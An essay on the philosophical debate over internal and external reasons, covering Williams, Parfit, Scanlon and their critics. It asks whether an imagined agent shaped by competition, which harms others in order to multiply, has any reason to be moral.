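# Internal and external reasons, and whether agents shaped by competition have any reason to be moral

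## What the question is and the terms it needs

In moral philosophy, the dispute over internal and external reasons is about whether a person's reasons for acting depend on what they already care about. The British philosopher Bernard Williams, whose 1979 paper introduced the two terms, held that they do. Derek Parfit and T. M. Scanlon held that some reasons apply to people whatever they care about. Most people care about others at least a little, so the two views often lead to the same conclusions about what someone has reason to do, but they differ over an agent who cares about nothing that morality protects.

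The copier is an imagined agent shaped by competition. It wants only to make more copies of itself, and it harms others whenever doing so helps it multiply. It is intelligent enough to follow every moral argument people give it, restate each one accurately, and even point out a gap in the reasoning, but it then carries on as before. Does the copier have a reason to stop harming others?

The dispute is over whether the harm the copier does gives it a reason to stop, even though nothing in it responds to harm. Its victims surely have reasons to stop it, but that is a separate question.

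### Reasons that favour and reasons that move

The word "reason" has at least two meanings here. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action, whether or not anyone acts on it. A motivating reason is the consideration for which someone acted.

Parfit (2001), in *Rationality and Reasons*, uses a story from his *Reasons and motivation* (1997) to show that a person can have a motivating reason without a normative reason, or the reverse. Parfit believes that his hotel is on fire and jumps into the canal, but there is no fire. His false belief gives him a motivating reason, but he has no normative reason to jump; he only thinks he has one. Now suppose that the canal is frozen and he hasn't noticed. The ice is a normative reason not to jump, but it can't motivate him because he doesn't know about it.

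Parfit adds that the jump may still be rational. On his account, the rationality of an act depends on the agent's beliefs, while reasons come from the facts. If a dangerous treatment would save your life but you have no idea that it would, you have most reason to take it, even though taking it would be irrational. An agent can therefore be fully rational and still miss a reason.

In both of Parfit's cases, the agent's reasons and motives differ because he is ignorant of a relevant fact. If the man knew about the ice, he would have a motive to stay where he is. The copier is a harder case because it is fully informed, including about whom it hurts and how much. If it has a normative reason to stop, then a fully informed agent can have a reason that doesn't motivate it. Internalists and externalists disagree about whether that is possible.

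A normative reason can be outweighed. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016), Maria Alvarez and Jonathan Way give the example of a joke that is funny, which is a reason to tell it, but that will embarrass someone, which is a reason not to and may outweigh the first. The claim that the copier has a reason to stop is therefore weaker than the claim that it ought to stop, all things considered. Many philosophers deny even the weaker claim.

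### Whether reasons depend on motives

Reasons internalism is the view that an agent has a normative reason only if that reason is suitably connected to the agent's motives. Reasons externalism is the view that some normative reasons, called external reasons, have no such connection.

Everyday examples make internalism appealing. *Reasons for Action* (Finlay and Schroeder, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) describes a couple, Max and Caroline, who are deciding whether to eat at a restaurant called the Alcove. Caroline mentions that the onion rings are the size of doughnuts, and Max mentions the parking. Each feels some pull from both points, which is a sign that they are reasons. If Caroline loathed onions, it would be odd to insist that the size of the onion rings still gave her a reason to go. Internalists think all reasons depend on the agent's motivations in this way. Externalists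 think the example doesn't generalize to cases such as a child in pain, where someone can have a reason to help without feeling any pull to do so.

Finlay and Schroeder treat internalism as a family of theses, one for each way of spelling out "suitably connected". On the simplest version, an agent has a reason to act only if doing so would serve a desire she has now. On other versions, it depends on what she would want, or be moved to do, under better conditions, such as having full information. Williams (1979), in *Internal and External Reasons*, starts from the agent's motivational set, or S, which contains everything that can move her, including desires, loyalties, projects, patterns of emotion and dispositions to evaluate. She has a reason to do something only if a sound deliberative route leads to it from S, meaning a course of reasoning and imagining that is free of false belief and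 ends in a motive to act. S need not be selfish. Williams hopes that it usually contains projects for the good of others, and these give internal reasons as readily as selfish desires do.

According to the summary of John McDowell's 1995 reply to Williams in *Internalism and Externalism in Ethics*, externalists claim that reasons exist independently of motives, and they can accept that some people cannot be moved by those reasons. The copier's indifference therefore does not by itself count against externalism.

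A moral requirement is what morality demands of an agent. A moral reason is a normative reason given by a moral consideration, such as another's suffering, not merely by the agent's own advantage. A thief who fears prison has a reason not to steal, but the threat of prison does not give him a moral reason.

Finlay and Schroeder use "moral rationalism" for the claim that a moral requirement always brings a normative reason with it. They show that it conflicts with two other attractive claims taken together, the simple desire-based view of reasons and the view that some acts are wrong for anyone, whatever they want. Suppose that holding back from ordering genocide would have served none of Hitler's desires. On the desire-based view, he then had no reason to hold back, and if moral rationalism is also right, the order was not wrong. Nearly everyone rejects that conclusion, and so must give up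 one of the three claims. Many philosophers give up the desire-based view. Relativists such as Gilbert Harman let wrongness vary with the agent. Philippa Foot, in 1972, gave up moral rationalism, which allows one to say that an act was monstrous and that its author had no reason to refrain. A philosopher can therefore accept that the copier acts wrongly and deny that the copier has a reason to stop.

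### Two different theses called internalism

Judgement internalism is the view that sincerely judging an act right or wrong necessarily brings some motivation. Connie Rosati, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006), distinguishes this view from reasons internalism by what each sets a condition on. Judgement internalists set a condition on judgements, so a state of mind that leaves a person wholly unmoved is not a sincere moral judgement. Reasons internalists set a condition on reasons, and a person may have a reason without making any judgement about it.

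The case for judgement internalism rests on how closely people's motives follow their moral opinions. In Rosati's example, Jones thinks abortion is wrong and joins protests outside a clinic. Thomson then argues her out of that opinion. Both sides would expect Jones to stop protesting. Judgement internalists think a necessary connection between judgement and motive best explains why she would stop, while their opponents explain it by a desire, common among decent people, to do what is right.

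The test case is the amoralist, who seems to make moral judgements but does not care. Judgement internalists say that such a person either has not mastered moral concepts or does not mean what he says, like a criminal who, hoping for a shorter sentence, tells the judge he knows he did "wrong". They make exceptions for depression and weakness of will. Their opponents take the amoralist at his word and point out that moral opinions affect people very differently.

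The copier resembles the amoralist. It follows moral arguments, but the story so far leaves open whether it accepts their conclusions. Judgement internalists must say that it does not, since it is unmoved, while their opponents can say that it might. Neither answer settles whether it has a reason to stop. Its victims' suffering could be a reason for the copier to stop even if it never judges that it is, and could fail to be one even if the copier sincerely says "this is wrong".

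The two theses are independent enough that philosophers have defended all four combinations. Michael Smith, Foot, McDowell and Russ Shafer-Landau can stand for them.

| | Accepts judgement internalism | Rejects judgement internalism |
|---|---|---|
| **Accepts reasons internalism** | Smith: reasons depend on what an agent would want with full information and no conflict among her desires; a rational person who judges an act right is moved to do it | Foot: reasons depend on an agent's own ends; someone without moral ends can call an act wrong and remain unmoved |
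| **Rejects reasons internalism** | McDowell: people can have reasons that no deliberation from their present motives would reach; whoever sees a situation as a virtuous person does is moved | Shafer-Landau: moral reasons hold whatever an agent wants; a person can sincerely judge an act wrong and remain unmoved |

The classifications of Smith and McDowell are rough. Smith counts as a reasons internalist because he ties reasons to what agents would want under ideal conditions, but he differs greatly from Williams in expecting all agents to want the same things under those conditions. McDowell holds that moral beliefs guarantee motivation only when they belong to a virtuous person's whole outlook, so he accepts judgement internalism in a restricted form.

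The shared name causes confusion, and not only in ethics. Sawyer (2014), in *Minds and Morals*, lists three debates between "internalism" and "externalism", one of them about how thoughts represent the world. Writers on the long-term future tend to use "internalism" on its own to mean the thesis about judgement. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay for the research group Forethought, ask whether people who come to hold correct moral beliefs would act on them. Their "internalists" and "externalists" disagree about whether belief in a moral claim is essentially motivating. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, asks whether a superintelligent machine would give up a destructive goal on learning the true morality. He notes that this would require a "moral internalism" that compels any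 sufficiently intelligent agent with moral knowledge to act on it. That is much stronger than the thesis in the table. Judgement internalists nearly always claim only that moral judgement brings some motivation, which other desires may defeat, and Rosati finds no contemporary philosopher who thinks that moral motivation ordinarily overrides everything else.

Both works are about what agents would do, so someone could accept every prediction in them and still have no view on whether an agent who ignores morality has a reason to be moral.

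### What selection explains

Selection occurs wherever things make copies of themselves, the copies resemble their originals, and some of the differences between them affect how many copies each one leaves. Fitness is expected success in leaving copies or descendants, relative to rivals. Small differences in fitness compound over generations. Suppose two lines of creatures start equal in number, and members of the first leave 1.10 offspring on average while members of the second leave 1.05. After a hundred generations the first line outnumbers the second by about a hundred to one, even if no creature in either line ever wanted that outcome.

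Selection need not involve genes. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe how it might act on values. People who care about the distant future may save more and have more children, and so come to make up more of the population or own more of its wealth. They also think it possible that humanity will never choose its future, and that evolutionary forces will explain the course of events better than deliberation does. Selection may even explain moral thinking. *Normative Judgments Motivation and Evolution* argues that concepts able to shape motives made those who had them better planners and cooperators, which gives some reason to regard such concepts as an adaptation.

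Fitness can explain why a motive is present even if the motive does not aim at fitness. Parental love is widespread because parents who felt it left more surviving descendants than parents who did not, but its object is the child. Few parents think about gene counts, and few would love a daughter less on learning that she will never have children. Such a parent goes on caring although the facts that made the motive common no longer favour it, so the motive's cause is separate from its aim. Besides normative and motivating reasons, Alvarez and Way recognise reasons that explain an action without favouring it or having motivated the agent, and explanations from fitness are of this sort.

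An agent produced by competition therefore need not care only about winning, since competition may have produced it by giving it other things to care about. Three imagined agents show the range of possible motives. Selection produced all three, but their motives have different aims.

The carer cares about its partners for their own sake. Its ancestors did well because others trusted and helped those who really cared, but the carer is not after trust or help. It goes on helping a partner who falls ill and can never repay it.

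The bargainer wants only the gains from cooperation. It keeps its promises as long as doing so benefits it, taking into account its reputation and the risk of punishment, and it feels nothing towards a partner who can neither reward nor punish it. It often does what a decent agent would do, but for a different reason. Alvarez and Way's corrupt Chancellor, for example, brings in a sugar tax that will reduce child obesity, but she does it to benefit her husband's drinks company.

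The copier wants only more copies of itself, so it helps or harms others depending on which leaves more copies. The aim of its motive is also the cause of that motive, but the example of parents shows that this is a special case.

Real creatures are mixtures of these three pure types. In a small group whose members meet every day and remember everything, an observer might not be able to tell the types apart.

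Do such agents have moral reasons, and what would follow for the future if they did? The second question is especially awkward for externalists. If the copier has an external reason to stop but never responds to it, it makes as many copies and does as much harm as it would without that reason.

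## Williams: reasons depend on what an agent already cares about

For Williams, the copier has a reason to stop harming others only if sound deliberation from its own S could lead it to stop.

In *Internal and external reasons*, Williams starts from sentences of the form "A has a reason to do X", which can be interpreted internally or externally. At first he leaves open whether there are two kinds of reason or only two kinds of statement about reasons.

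The simplest version of internalism holds that an agent has a reason to do something if and only if doing it would serve one of the agent's desires. Williams calls this the sub-Humean model. People sometimes attribute it to David Hume, who denied that reason alone can produce a motive, but Hume's view was more complicated. Williams thinks the model is too crude, and he arrives at four propositions by correcting it.

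### Gin, petrol and the four propositions

The first proposition is that a statement about someone's internal reasons is false if her S contains nothing suitable. If you tell a friend she has a reason to see a film, but nothing in her S, not even curiosity, would draw her to it, you are wrong.

The second proposition deals with false beliefs. A man wants a gin and tonic and believes the bottle in front of him holds gin, but it holds petrol. Williams finds it very odd to say that the man has a reason to mix the stuff with tonic and drink it. Yet if he does drink it, his desire and his belief explain why, just as they would if the bottle held gin. Williams refuses to conclude from this that the man had a reason, because doing so would make internal reasons a matter of explanation alone and leave out the agent's rationality.

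He concludes that a member of S gives no reason for an act if it exists only because of a false belief, or if the agent wrongly thinks the act would satisfy it. The petrol case meets both conditions. The man wants to drink what is in this bottle only because he is mistaken about the contents. His desire to drink gin doesn't depend on that mistake, but drinking from this bottle won't satisfy it. He still acts rationally, given what he believes. Parfit draws the same conclusion about jumping from a hotel that is not on fire, so internalists and externalists can agree about mistakes of this kind.

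The third proposition, which follows from this, is that people can be wrong about their own internal reasons. The man with the petrol thinks he has a reason that he lacks. Someone else may have a reason without knowing it, because she is ignorant of a fact that would move her. Williams adds that this fact must bear fairly closely on what she is doing, or we should say only that she would have a reason if she knew it. She may also be unaware of something in her own S, such as an unconscious wish. If her act relates to the wish only symbolically, the wish might explain the act without giving her a reason for it.

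The fourth proposition is that an agent can discover internal reasons by deliberating. If an informed observer can truly say that a person has a reason, the person could in principle reach the same conclusion herself. She need not conclude that she should act on that reason, since she may have stronger reasons to do something else.

### What deliberation can add and remove

How much an agent has reason to do therefore depends on what deliberation can achieve, which Williams thinks is a great deal. On his view, practical reasoning takes more than discovering that one thing causes another. It begins when someone concludes that she has a reason to do something because it is the most economical or pleasant way of getting what she wants, a choice shaped by other things she cares about.

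Much deliberation has little to do with finding means to an end. Someone who wants both to travel and to look after an ageing parent may work out that she can do one after the other. If she can't do both, she can ask which matters more to her, and she can answer without measuring them on a common scale. Or she may want something vague, such as an entertaining evening, and have to decide what would count as one.

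Imagination can change S itself. A man who campaigns for a new road past his village may stop wanting it once he pictures the traffic clearly. Someone who imagines an unfamiliar life in detail may likewise come to want it. Other people can help her imagine it, and Williams thinks this matters for politics as well as for private decisions.

So internalism allows that people can have reason to do things they don't already feel like doing. The projects in S need not be selfish, and Queloz (2024), in *Internalism from the ethnographic stance*, points out that on Williams's view they need not be self-centred either. A Romantic artist may want a great work to exist only if he creates it, but someone who wants a famine to end need not mind who ends it.

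The account has an uncomfortable consequence for needs. Suppose a man needs a medicine but says, consistently and persuasively, that he has no interest in his health. If this is true, no false belief lies behind it, and no deliberation from his other motives would change it, Williams accepts that the man has no internal reason to take the medicine. He adds that we seldom know all this about anyone. When we insist that such a man has a reason, we are usually assuming that at some level he wants to be well. We can't assume anything similar about the copier, because the story stipulates that it wants only more copies of itself.

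### Owen Wingrave and the argument against external reasons

Sometimes a speaker insists that an agent has a reason without making any such assumption. In Henry James's story *Owen Wingrave*, Owen's family press him to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers and family pride demands it. Owen hates everything about military life. Williams imagines the family saying that there is a reason for Owen to join, and refusing to withdraw the claim when they learn that nothing in his S would lead him to do so. They mean that he has an external reason, and Williams asks whether such a claim could be true.

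Williams's argument that it could not runs roughly as follows.

1. If something is a reason for a person to act, then he could act for that reason, and it would then be part of the explanation of what he did.
2. An external reason cannot explain an action by itself. If Owen has an external reason to enlist, he had it while he hated the army and had no motive to join. Only something that moves a person can explain what he does intentionally.
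3. Something in Owen's mind must therefore link the reason to the action, and the obvious candidate is belief. He might enlist because he now believes that his family's tradition of military honour is a reason to enlist.
4. Someone with that belief already has a motive. Williams grants that believing something to be a reason tends to move people, allowing for weakness of will. But then an internal reason statement is true of Owen once he has the belief. To find out what is special about external reasons, we have to look at how he comes to believe in one.
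5. He has to come to believe it in the right way. His family's speeches might stir him into both the belief and the motive, but that would not satisfy an externalist. Owen must acquire the motive because he comes to believe the statement, and he must believe it because he is considering the matter correctly.
6. To consider the matter correctly is to deliberate correctly. So the external statement must mean, or at least imply, that if Owen deliberated rationally he would acquire a motive to enlist, whatever motives he had at the start.
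7. But Owen has no motive to deliberate from. If his existing motives led rationally to enlisting, he would have had an internal reason all along. If they do not, rational deliberation cannot take him there.

Williams concludes that external reason statements, when we isolate them properly, are false or incoherent, or else misleading ways of saying something different.

Williams considers the reply that every rational agent has a general disposition to do whatever he believes he has reason to do. Owen would then need no prior interest in the army, since believing he had a reason to enlist would trigger the disposition. Williams answers that this only postpones the problem, because we still don't know what that belief could be about if it were true. If it is the belief that rational deliberation would lead Owen to enlist, then step 7 gives grounds for thinking it false, and a disposition to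 act on it doesn't make it true.

### Why Williams calls the charge of irrationality bluff

Williams can reject external reasons and still criticize people who behave badly. He thinks it can be sensible to call them inconsiderate, cruel, selfish or imprudent, or to say that things would be much better if they had other motives. We can say the same to the copier. Williams later gave the example of a man who treats his wife badly and does not care, and Scanlon replied to it.

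Williams objects to presenting the criticism as a claim about the agent's reasons after conceding that nothing in the agent's S supports it. Telling someone that he is ignoring a reason he has suggests that he is irrational. Williams thinks this suggestion has no basis if the speaker has given up any claim about where the person's deliberation would lead, and he calls it "bluff".

The Wingrave case raises a further difficulty for externalists. Most of them would think Owen's family mistaken in saying that he has a reason to enlist, since he probably has none. But the family almost certainly do not mean that rational deliberation would change his mind. An externalist who explains reason statements in terms of rational deliberation must therefore say either that the family's words mean something they don't intend, or that the words have a different meaning when someone uses them to state a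 truth.

The charge of bluff works only against an externalist who accuses the agent of irrationality. Parfit does not have to, since on his account even a fully rational person can miss a reason. Finlay (2009), in *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons*, quotes a 1995 reply to McDowell in which Williams conceded that he was wrong to make "irrational" the crucial term. Williams still held that a statement about a person's reasons should say something special about that person, and not merely apply a general moral judgement to him. That objection still applies to Parfit. If the copier's "reason to stop" amounts to no more than the fact that its victims suffer and that stopping would be better, Williams would ask why we should call it the copier's reason.

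### How far deliberation reaches

Step 7 depends on what counts as a rational route from Owen's motives, which Williams deliberately leaves open. He says that practical reasoning involves imagination and trial and error, and that it shades into inspiration and conversion with no fixed line between them. How much a person has reason to do is therefore somewhat vague.

Williams thinks this vagueness is a problem only for his opponents. An internalist can accept that it is sometimes unclear whether a person has a reason. An externalist who accuses people of irrationality needs to know exactly what rationality requires. But the vagueness also weakens Williams's own argument. According to Finlay, Rachel Cohon objected that nobody can judge whether S limits the results of rational deliberation without a definite idea of what rational deliberation is. If a sudden conversion to military life might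 count as deliberation, it is unclear why deliberation couldn't lead Owen to enlist. Williams can answer that if the conversion does count, Owen had an internal reason after all. That protects internalism, but internalism then excludes very little until someone specifies the limits of deliberation.

Williams never gave a complete list of the permitted steps, but he did settle on a preferred wording of the condition, the formula about a sound deliberative route from S, which Queloz quotes from a postscript of 2001. Unlike the sub-Humean model, it states only a necessary condition for having a reason. Williams also compared the internalist to an informed and imaginative adviser who takes the phrase "If I were you" seriously. Such an adviser reasons from what the other person cares about, rather than recommending what he himself would want in that person's place.

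### Does the explanatory step beg the question?

The argument rests on the requirement in step 1 that a reason must be able to explain action. Williams later described this link between reasons and explanation as a fundamental motivation for internalism. Sobel (2001), in *Explanation, Internalism, and Reasons for Action*, tries several ways of stating the link precisely.

Sobel concludes that the explanatory condition is either too weak to support internalism or identical to it. If the condition requires only that the agent could perform the act, many acts that she has no reason to perform meet it. It is still too weak if it requires only that there is some possible situation in which the consideration moves her to act. Radical brain surgery could give a woman with no interest in counting blades of grass such an interest, so considerations in favour of counting would meet the condition. An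 externalist can accept a condition this loose, and Sobel thinks that McDowell does. To rule out external reasons, the condition must require that the consideration moves her when she deliberates soundly from the motives she actually has, which is internalism itself.

This is a serious objection to step 1 taken alone, but Williams also appeals to sound deliberation at steps 5 and 6. He gets this idea from his opponent, who wants Owen to acquire the belief by considering the matter correctly, so the argument is not openly circular. However, it assumes that considering something correctly is the same as reasoning one's way to it from existing motives, which McDowell denies. On his view, someone may come to see a situation as a virtuous person does through a kind of conversion, and then see it correctly, although no reasoning from his earlier motives would have led him there. Williams needs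 some ground for ruling this out, and step 6 does not provide one.

Sobel also doubts Williams's account of what "sound" includes. Williams builds correct information into sound deliberation but leaves out moral and prudential concern. In a 1989 paper, he justifies this by claiming that every rational deliberator has in his S a general interest in being correctly informed. Sobel replies that Williams gives no argument for this claim, although he demands one from anybody who wants to build in morality. Even if the claim is true, it doesn't show that correct information is part of sound deliberation. If every rational agent wanted to see great paintings and not cheap imitations, it would not follow that sound deliberation takes place in front of great paintings. Sobel agrees that sound deliberation involves knowing the facts, but thinks that the internalist should defend this without appealing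 to what agents want.

Sobel also argues that internalism is false even if reasons do depend on motives. Imagine a distinctive taste that people are glad to have tried once and never want again. Someone who has tried it would advise her earlier self to do so, but she has no wish to repeat it. The earlier self seems to have a reason to try it, but she loses that reason by becoming fully informed. Sobel calls such reasons "fragile". He thinks a person's reasons depend on what a fully informed version of her would recommend to her as she is, not on what would move the informed version. Williams might answer that the earlier self can act on a friend's word that she will be glad to have tried the taste. That seems right about this case, though it may not cover every fragile reason. Either way, the objection does not help the copier's victims, because Sobel's fully informed adviser would still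 start from what the copier cares about.

Lillehammer (2000), in *The Doctrine of Internal Reasons*, attacks the idea of a sound route and leaves the explanatory step unchallenged. If the agent's own desires determine which routes are sound, then any principle he endorses will do, including the principle of acting only on false beliefs. Nobody can follow that principle, because he would need true beliefs about which of his beliefs are false. Nor is a route sound whenever it gets the agent what he wants, since a blunder may happen to do that. So the standard of soundness must hold whatever the agent wants. But deliberating is something people do, so if it has such standards, Lillehammer argues, people have external reasons to deliberate in some ways and not in others.

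An internalist can resist the last step, because a standard for assessing an activity is not automatically a reason to engage in it. A proof can be valid even if nobody has any reason to write it down, and a deliberation can be sound even if the agent has no reason to carry it out. This reply avoids the move to external reasons, but it makes Lillehammer's other question more pressing. If the standard for sound deliberation gives the agent no reason, why should the result of meeting it determine what reasons he has?

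He also raises the case of a bad deliberator who cannot imagine how his acts affect others. If he could, he would want to behave differently, but he would need something like therapy to get there, because he cannot reach that motive by deliberating as he is now. An internalist must either deny that he has a reason to change or appeal to what he would want if he had the missing ability. The second answer is more plausible, but it gives up the idea that a person could reach his reasons by deliberating as he is. The copier may also be a bad deliberator of this sort, since it could know how much its victims suffer and still be unable to imagine it.

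### Finlay's repair

Finlay thinks that nearly everyone has misread the argument. On the usual reading, Williams claims that a consideration is a reason for someone only if believing it can move him, that it can move him only if something in his subjective motivational set (S) enables it to, and that external reasons by definition lack any such connection to S. Finlay shows that this argument fails however we understand "can" and "S".

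If "can move him" means that it would move him if he were ideally rational, most philosophers accept the first claim. But then an externalist will say that an ideally rational person might have concerns that this man lacks, such as concern for others. If it means that it would move him after sound deliberation from his actual motives, externalists deny the first claim. The argument also depends on what S contains. If S contains only desires and similar states, Williams is assuming without argument that belief alone never moves anyone, although he grants in the Owen case that it might. If S contains every disposition to respond to anything, it is trivially true that a consideration can move a person only through something in S, and the argument depends entirely on the disputed first claim.

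Finlay proposes that Williams instead starts from what the word "reason" means. In 1963 the American philosopher Donald Davidson had argued that giving the reason that justifies an action means explaining the action in a certain way, by citing the agent's desires and beliefs. The petrol case is a problem for Davidson because we can explain the man's drinking this way even though he has no reason to drink. On Finlay's reading, Williams solves the problem by changing what the reason explains. The fact that a glass contains gin is a reason for a man to drink from it if that fact explains why he would have some motive to do so after deliberating soundly. Since it is a reason for him, he must also be able to discover the explanation himself. On this picture, deliberating includes gathering evidence about what one would do after thinking clearly, and why.

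This makes better sense of step 6, where Williams seems to assert without explanation what external reason statements must mean. If a reason is an explanation of this sort, then to believe in an external reason is to believe that something would move you after sound deliberation, whatever your present motives are. But your motives are the only evidence you have about what would move you. You cannot rely on the fact that the belief would move you once you held it, because on those grounds you could believe that anything was a reason. Finlay compares this to Baron Munchhausen pulling himself out of a swamp by his own hair.

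The reading also gives Williams a better answer about sound deliberation. Telling an amoralist that she would do the right thing if she cared about morality puts no pressure on her. Telling her that she has a reason is meant to, so it must appeal to something she already accepts. Finlay suggests we can assume that anyone deciding what to do values getting the facts right and reasoning well. Sobel's point about paintings loses some force here, because people do not look to paintings to decide what to do.

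This reading removes the circularity, but it makes the argument depend entirely on a definition of "reason". Finlay, who aims to interpret Williams rather than defend him, calls that definition the argument's weakest point. Even if a reason is an explanation, it might explain something other than the agent's being moved. Finlay's own view is that it may explain why acting would be good in some respect. On that definition, the pain of the copier's victims is a reason for it to stop, because their pain explains why stopping would be good, whatever is in the copier's S. Williams would object that this is not specific to the copier, but the objection will not trouble someone who thinks "counts in favour" is explanation enough of what a reason is.

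On Finlay's reading, the argument also applies to fewer opponents. It applies to those who think that a person can recognise a reason without relying on any information about his own psychology, as Thomas Nagel argued in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). It does not apply to those who say that an agent can have a reason that would never move him, even if he recognised it. In 1979 Williams simply assumed that such a reason was impossible and that his opponents agreed. Yet an externalist may want to say that the copier has exactly this kind of reason, so the most famous argument against external reasons does not settle the copier's case.

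### Reasons that do not mention motives

Another objection to Williams concerns how people think when they act on moral reasons. Brad Hooker pointed out in 1987 that people often deliberate from values or requirements that they believe hold regardless of what they want. Someone who gives to famine relief thinks about the famine, and something would be wrong with her if she first had to check that she wanted people not to starve.

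Queloz agrees that it would, and argues that Williams does too. Many readers, including Parfit and Scanlon, have taken internalism to be a rule about what agents should count as a reason. Queloz thinks this reading conflicts with Williams's criticism of what he called moral self-indulgence, the fault of a person who is moved less by other people's needs than by the thought of his own generosity. A generous person attends to what someone needs, so it would be strange for Williams to recommend that people consult their own motives before helping.

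Queloz's solution, drawn from Williams's later writings, is that motives can be expressed in deliberation without appearing in it. Someone who believes that every human being deserves equal consideration thinks about what people deserve, and this thought expresses her motives even though she does not reason from the premise "I desire equality". Queloz compares S to the eyes, which are necessary for seeing but do not appear in what one sees. Williams said directly in 2001 that something can be a reason for a person because of his S without his thinking of it as a reason because of his S.

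Queloz presents internalism as an explanation given from what Williams called the "ethnographic stance", not as advice about how to deliberate. An ethnographer can learn to think as the people around her do, and see why certain things count as reasons for them, without adopting those reasons herself. People can also take this stance toward themselves. While deliberating, the donor sees a reason that doesn't depend on her. When she steps back, she can see that it strikes her as a reason because of the kind of person she is. Similarly, the carer helps a sick partner because the partner is ill, but the illness wouldn't strike the carer as a reason if it didn't care about the partner.

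This second view might seem to undermine the first, because the donor might not go on giving wholeheartedly if she thought that her reason depended on motives she might not have had. Williams worried about this in the 1980s. Queloz argues that Williams found an answer in *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), which tells a partly imaginary story of how people came to value truth for its own sake. In the story, people need accurate information from one another, and a practice of truthfulness meets that need reliably only if they value truth as more than a means. Understanding why the practice exists can therefore strengthen someone's confidence in it. Williams did not expect this kind of explanation to support every moral idea, and it works only for people who share the needs in question.

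Queloz's reading removes a bad objection to internalism, but it gives no new argument against external reasons. An ethnographer living among copiers could learn to reason just as they do, and she would find that they never treat a victim's pain as a reason to stop. Williams would conclude that they have no such reason, but McDowell could accept everything she had learned and conclude that they have a reason they cannot see.

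## Parfit and Scanlon: some reasons hold whatever an agent cares about

Parfit and Scanlon agree with McDowell that an agent can have a reason it will never recognize. Parfit argues that Williams confuses what moves people with what they should do, and that facts such as what agony feels like give everyone reasons. Scanlon starts from what people commit themselves to when they judge that they have a reason.

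Parfit and Scanlon both discuss an example that Williams published in 1989. A man treats his wife badly. When someone tells him that he has a reason to treat her better, he answers that he doesn't care, and informed, rational deliberation would not change this. Williams is willing to call him inconsiderate, selfish or brutal, but asks what anyone would add by saying that the man also has a reason to behave differently.

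### Motivating force and normative force

Parfit, in *Normativity* (2006), replies that saying the man has a reason to be kinder adds exactly what Williams denies, since someone who says only that it would be better if he were kinder has not claimed that he has such a reason. Williams finds this further claim obscure, and Parfit suspects that this is because Williams assumes what Parfit calls Analytical Internalism. On that view, "this man has reasons to treat his wife better" means that he would be motivated to do so if he deliberated rationally on the facts. If the words meant that, it would be hard to see what externalists could be saying once they admit that deliberation would not motivate him. But an internalist does not have to define the words this way. She can hold that nobody has a reason unless deliberation could move him, and still understand the externalist's claim well enough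 to reject it.

This reply relies on a distinction between motivating and normative force. A consideration has motivating force for someone if it moves him, or would move him under certain conditions, and normative force if it counts in favour of his doing something. Parfit thinks that Williams reduces normative force to motivating force. Williams says that a claim about someone's reasons is already normative if it corrects his factual beliefs, for instance by telling him that he would want to act differently if he knew a certain fact. Parfit thinks that such a claim is still about what the person would want if he were better informed, and leaves open what he should do.

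Parfit uses a burning building to illustrate the gap between believing that one should act and being motivated to do so. Suppose he comes to believe that he should jump, since jumping is the only way to save his life. He must still decide to jump, and if he is irrational he may not. A fully rational person would move from the belief to the decision automatically, which makes it easy to overlook that the belief and the motive are distinct.

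Williams also asked what "leverage" external reasons would give anyone over a fanatical Nazi. Parfit answers that one could ask the same about wrongness. The wrongness of the Nazis' acts didn't influence the Nazis, yet few people conclude that their acts weren't wrong. On Williams's picture, a claim about reasons can either move people to act differently or merely label them as vile. Parfit adds a third possibility, that the claim is true and these people should act differently. "Our aim is, not influence, but truth," he writes. But he thinks Williams is right to give up many philosophers' hope of finding a moral argument that was bound to move everyone.

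Parfit finds the same confusion in many other writers. J. L. Mackie denied that there are objective values, but he assumed that if there were, recognising one would by itself tend to make people act. In *The Possibility of Altruism*, the young Thomas Nagel deliberately treated ethics as a branch of psychology because he thought it could not otherwise be objective. Parfit counts the older Nagel among those who did most to challenge that approach.

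On a loose reading, Parfit can accept the first step of Williams's argument about Owen Wingrave, that people can act on the reasons they have, since the man above the frozen canal would take account of the ice if he knew about it. The important disagreement is over Williams's later claim that an external reason statement implies that Owen would acquire a motive if he deliberated rationally. Parfit distinguishes two kinds of rationality, in passages of *On What Matters* (2011) that Smith quotes at length in *Parfit's Mistaken Metaethics*. People are procedurally rational if they deliberate in the right way, which includes imagining the effects of their acts fully, estimating probabilities correctly and avoiding wishful thinking. To be substantively rational, they must also care about the things they have decisive reason to care about. If "rationally" means procedurally, Parfit denies that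 a reason implies any such motive. If it means substantively, he can accept the implication, but then it no longer matters that Owen's existing motives don't lead to enlisting, because a substantively rational person may have concerns that Owen lacks.

This does mean that Parfit sometimes calls a fully informed person less than fully rational, which sounds like the charge that Williams dismissed as bluff. But Parfit starts from the claim that the person has a reason and faults his rationality for failing to respond to it, rather than inferring the reason from the irrationality. An internalist will reject that starting point, but she can't complain that the charge is baseless.

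The distinction shows that "he has a reason, though nothing would move him" makes sense, but not that anybody has such a reason. Parfit himself points out that some externalists believe only in external reasons of prudence and agree with Williams that a wrongdoer may have no reason to stop. Some also doubt that the two kinds of force can be so independent. Tilley (1997), in *Motivation and Practical Reasons*, argues that a fact must be capable of moving an agent to be a reason for him, and that this requirement, properly interpreted, survives the stock objections. As with Williams's version, how much the requirement rules out depends on what "capable" covers. Parfit uses cases to argue that external reasons exist.

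### What makes an aim worth having

Parfit holds that facts give people reasons. Fingerprints on a gun give a detective a reason to believe something, and the fact that an ambulance would save a life gives a bystander a reason to call one. Facts about what a thing is like also give people reasons to want it. On this view a person's aims give her reasons only indirectly. If an act would achieve one of her aims, that counts in its favour because of whatever makes the aim worth having.

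Suppose a man wants to touch every lamp post in his city. He gets no pleasure from it, he wouldn't be upset if he failed, and nothing good would come of it. On the simple desire-based view, this desire gives him a reason to touch them, but Parfit thinks it doesn't. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books called this position radical, since most people assume that wanting something is reason enough to pursue it, other things being equal.

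Parfit's main example of an object that gives reasons is agony. On his view, the conscious state of having a sensation that one intensely dislikes is bad, though the sensation is not bad in itself. The dislike is not a response to any reason, and nobody makes a mistake by liking a taste that others hate. But the badness of the state gives a reason to want not to be in it.

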